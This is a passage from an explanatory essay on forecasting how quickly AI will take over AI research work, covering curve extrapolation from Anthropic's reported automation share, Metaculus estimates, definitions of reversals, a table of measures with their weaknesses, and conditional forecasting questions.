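On Anthropic's present figures, the share passed 10% at some point between February and August 2026. If the February figure is treated as exactly 1%, a straight line through the two figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% in late 2027. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, so neither result is a forecast. Lifland and colleagues used Anthropic's fuller graph of automation levels and estimated that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in late 2027, but that is a different milestone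 from a 90% share.

The straight line takes 19 months to go from 10% to 90%, and the logistic curve takes about seven. Someone can therefore be sure when the process starts but very unsure how long it will last. The length needs its own forecast because medians don't simply add up. Metaculus users put the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence at 28 months, with a middle range of about 8 to 117. Adding 28 months to their date for weakly general AI gives superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median for the first general AI system. The questions attracted different numbers of people and set different tests, so individual forecasters didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the sum can't be used to predict the order of events.

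A reversal might be defined as a fall of ten percentage points that lasts six months under the same rating rules. The forecaster should also record the reason. The share will fall if a company restricts its AI agents after a security incident, even though the systems are as capable as before. It may also fall only because the company changes how it rates tasks.

The last step keeps progress on one measure from passing as progress on another.

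| What to forecast | Possible measure | Latest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Research tasks AI completes without help | OpenAI's "intern", September 2026 | People still direct it and often step in |
| Use | Share of research work AI leads | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Effect on research | Pace at which new models improve | 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic, October 2026 | Depends on the choice of tests and models |
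| Economic effect | Output per hour outside AI companies | Not covered by these reports | Slow to appear and hard to attribute to AI |

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analyst includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

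Conditional questions can connect the rows. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to AI progress and society under several hypothetical results. A similar question here would be how fast output per hour will grow in the three years after AI leads half of the research at a major AI company. A forecaster who expects AI to reach that share soon but thinks businesses will be slow to adopt the results could give an early date and a low growth rate, and later find out which of the two was wrong.
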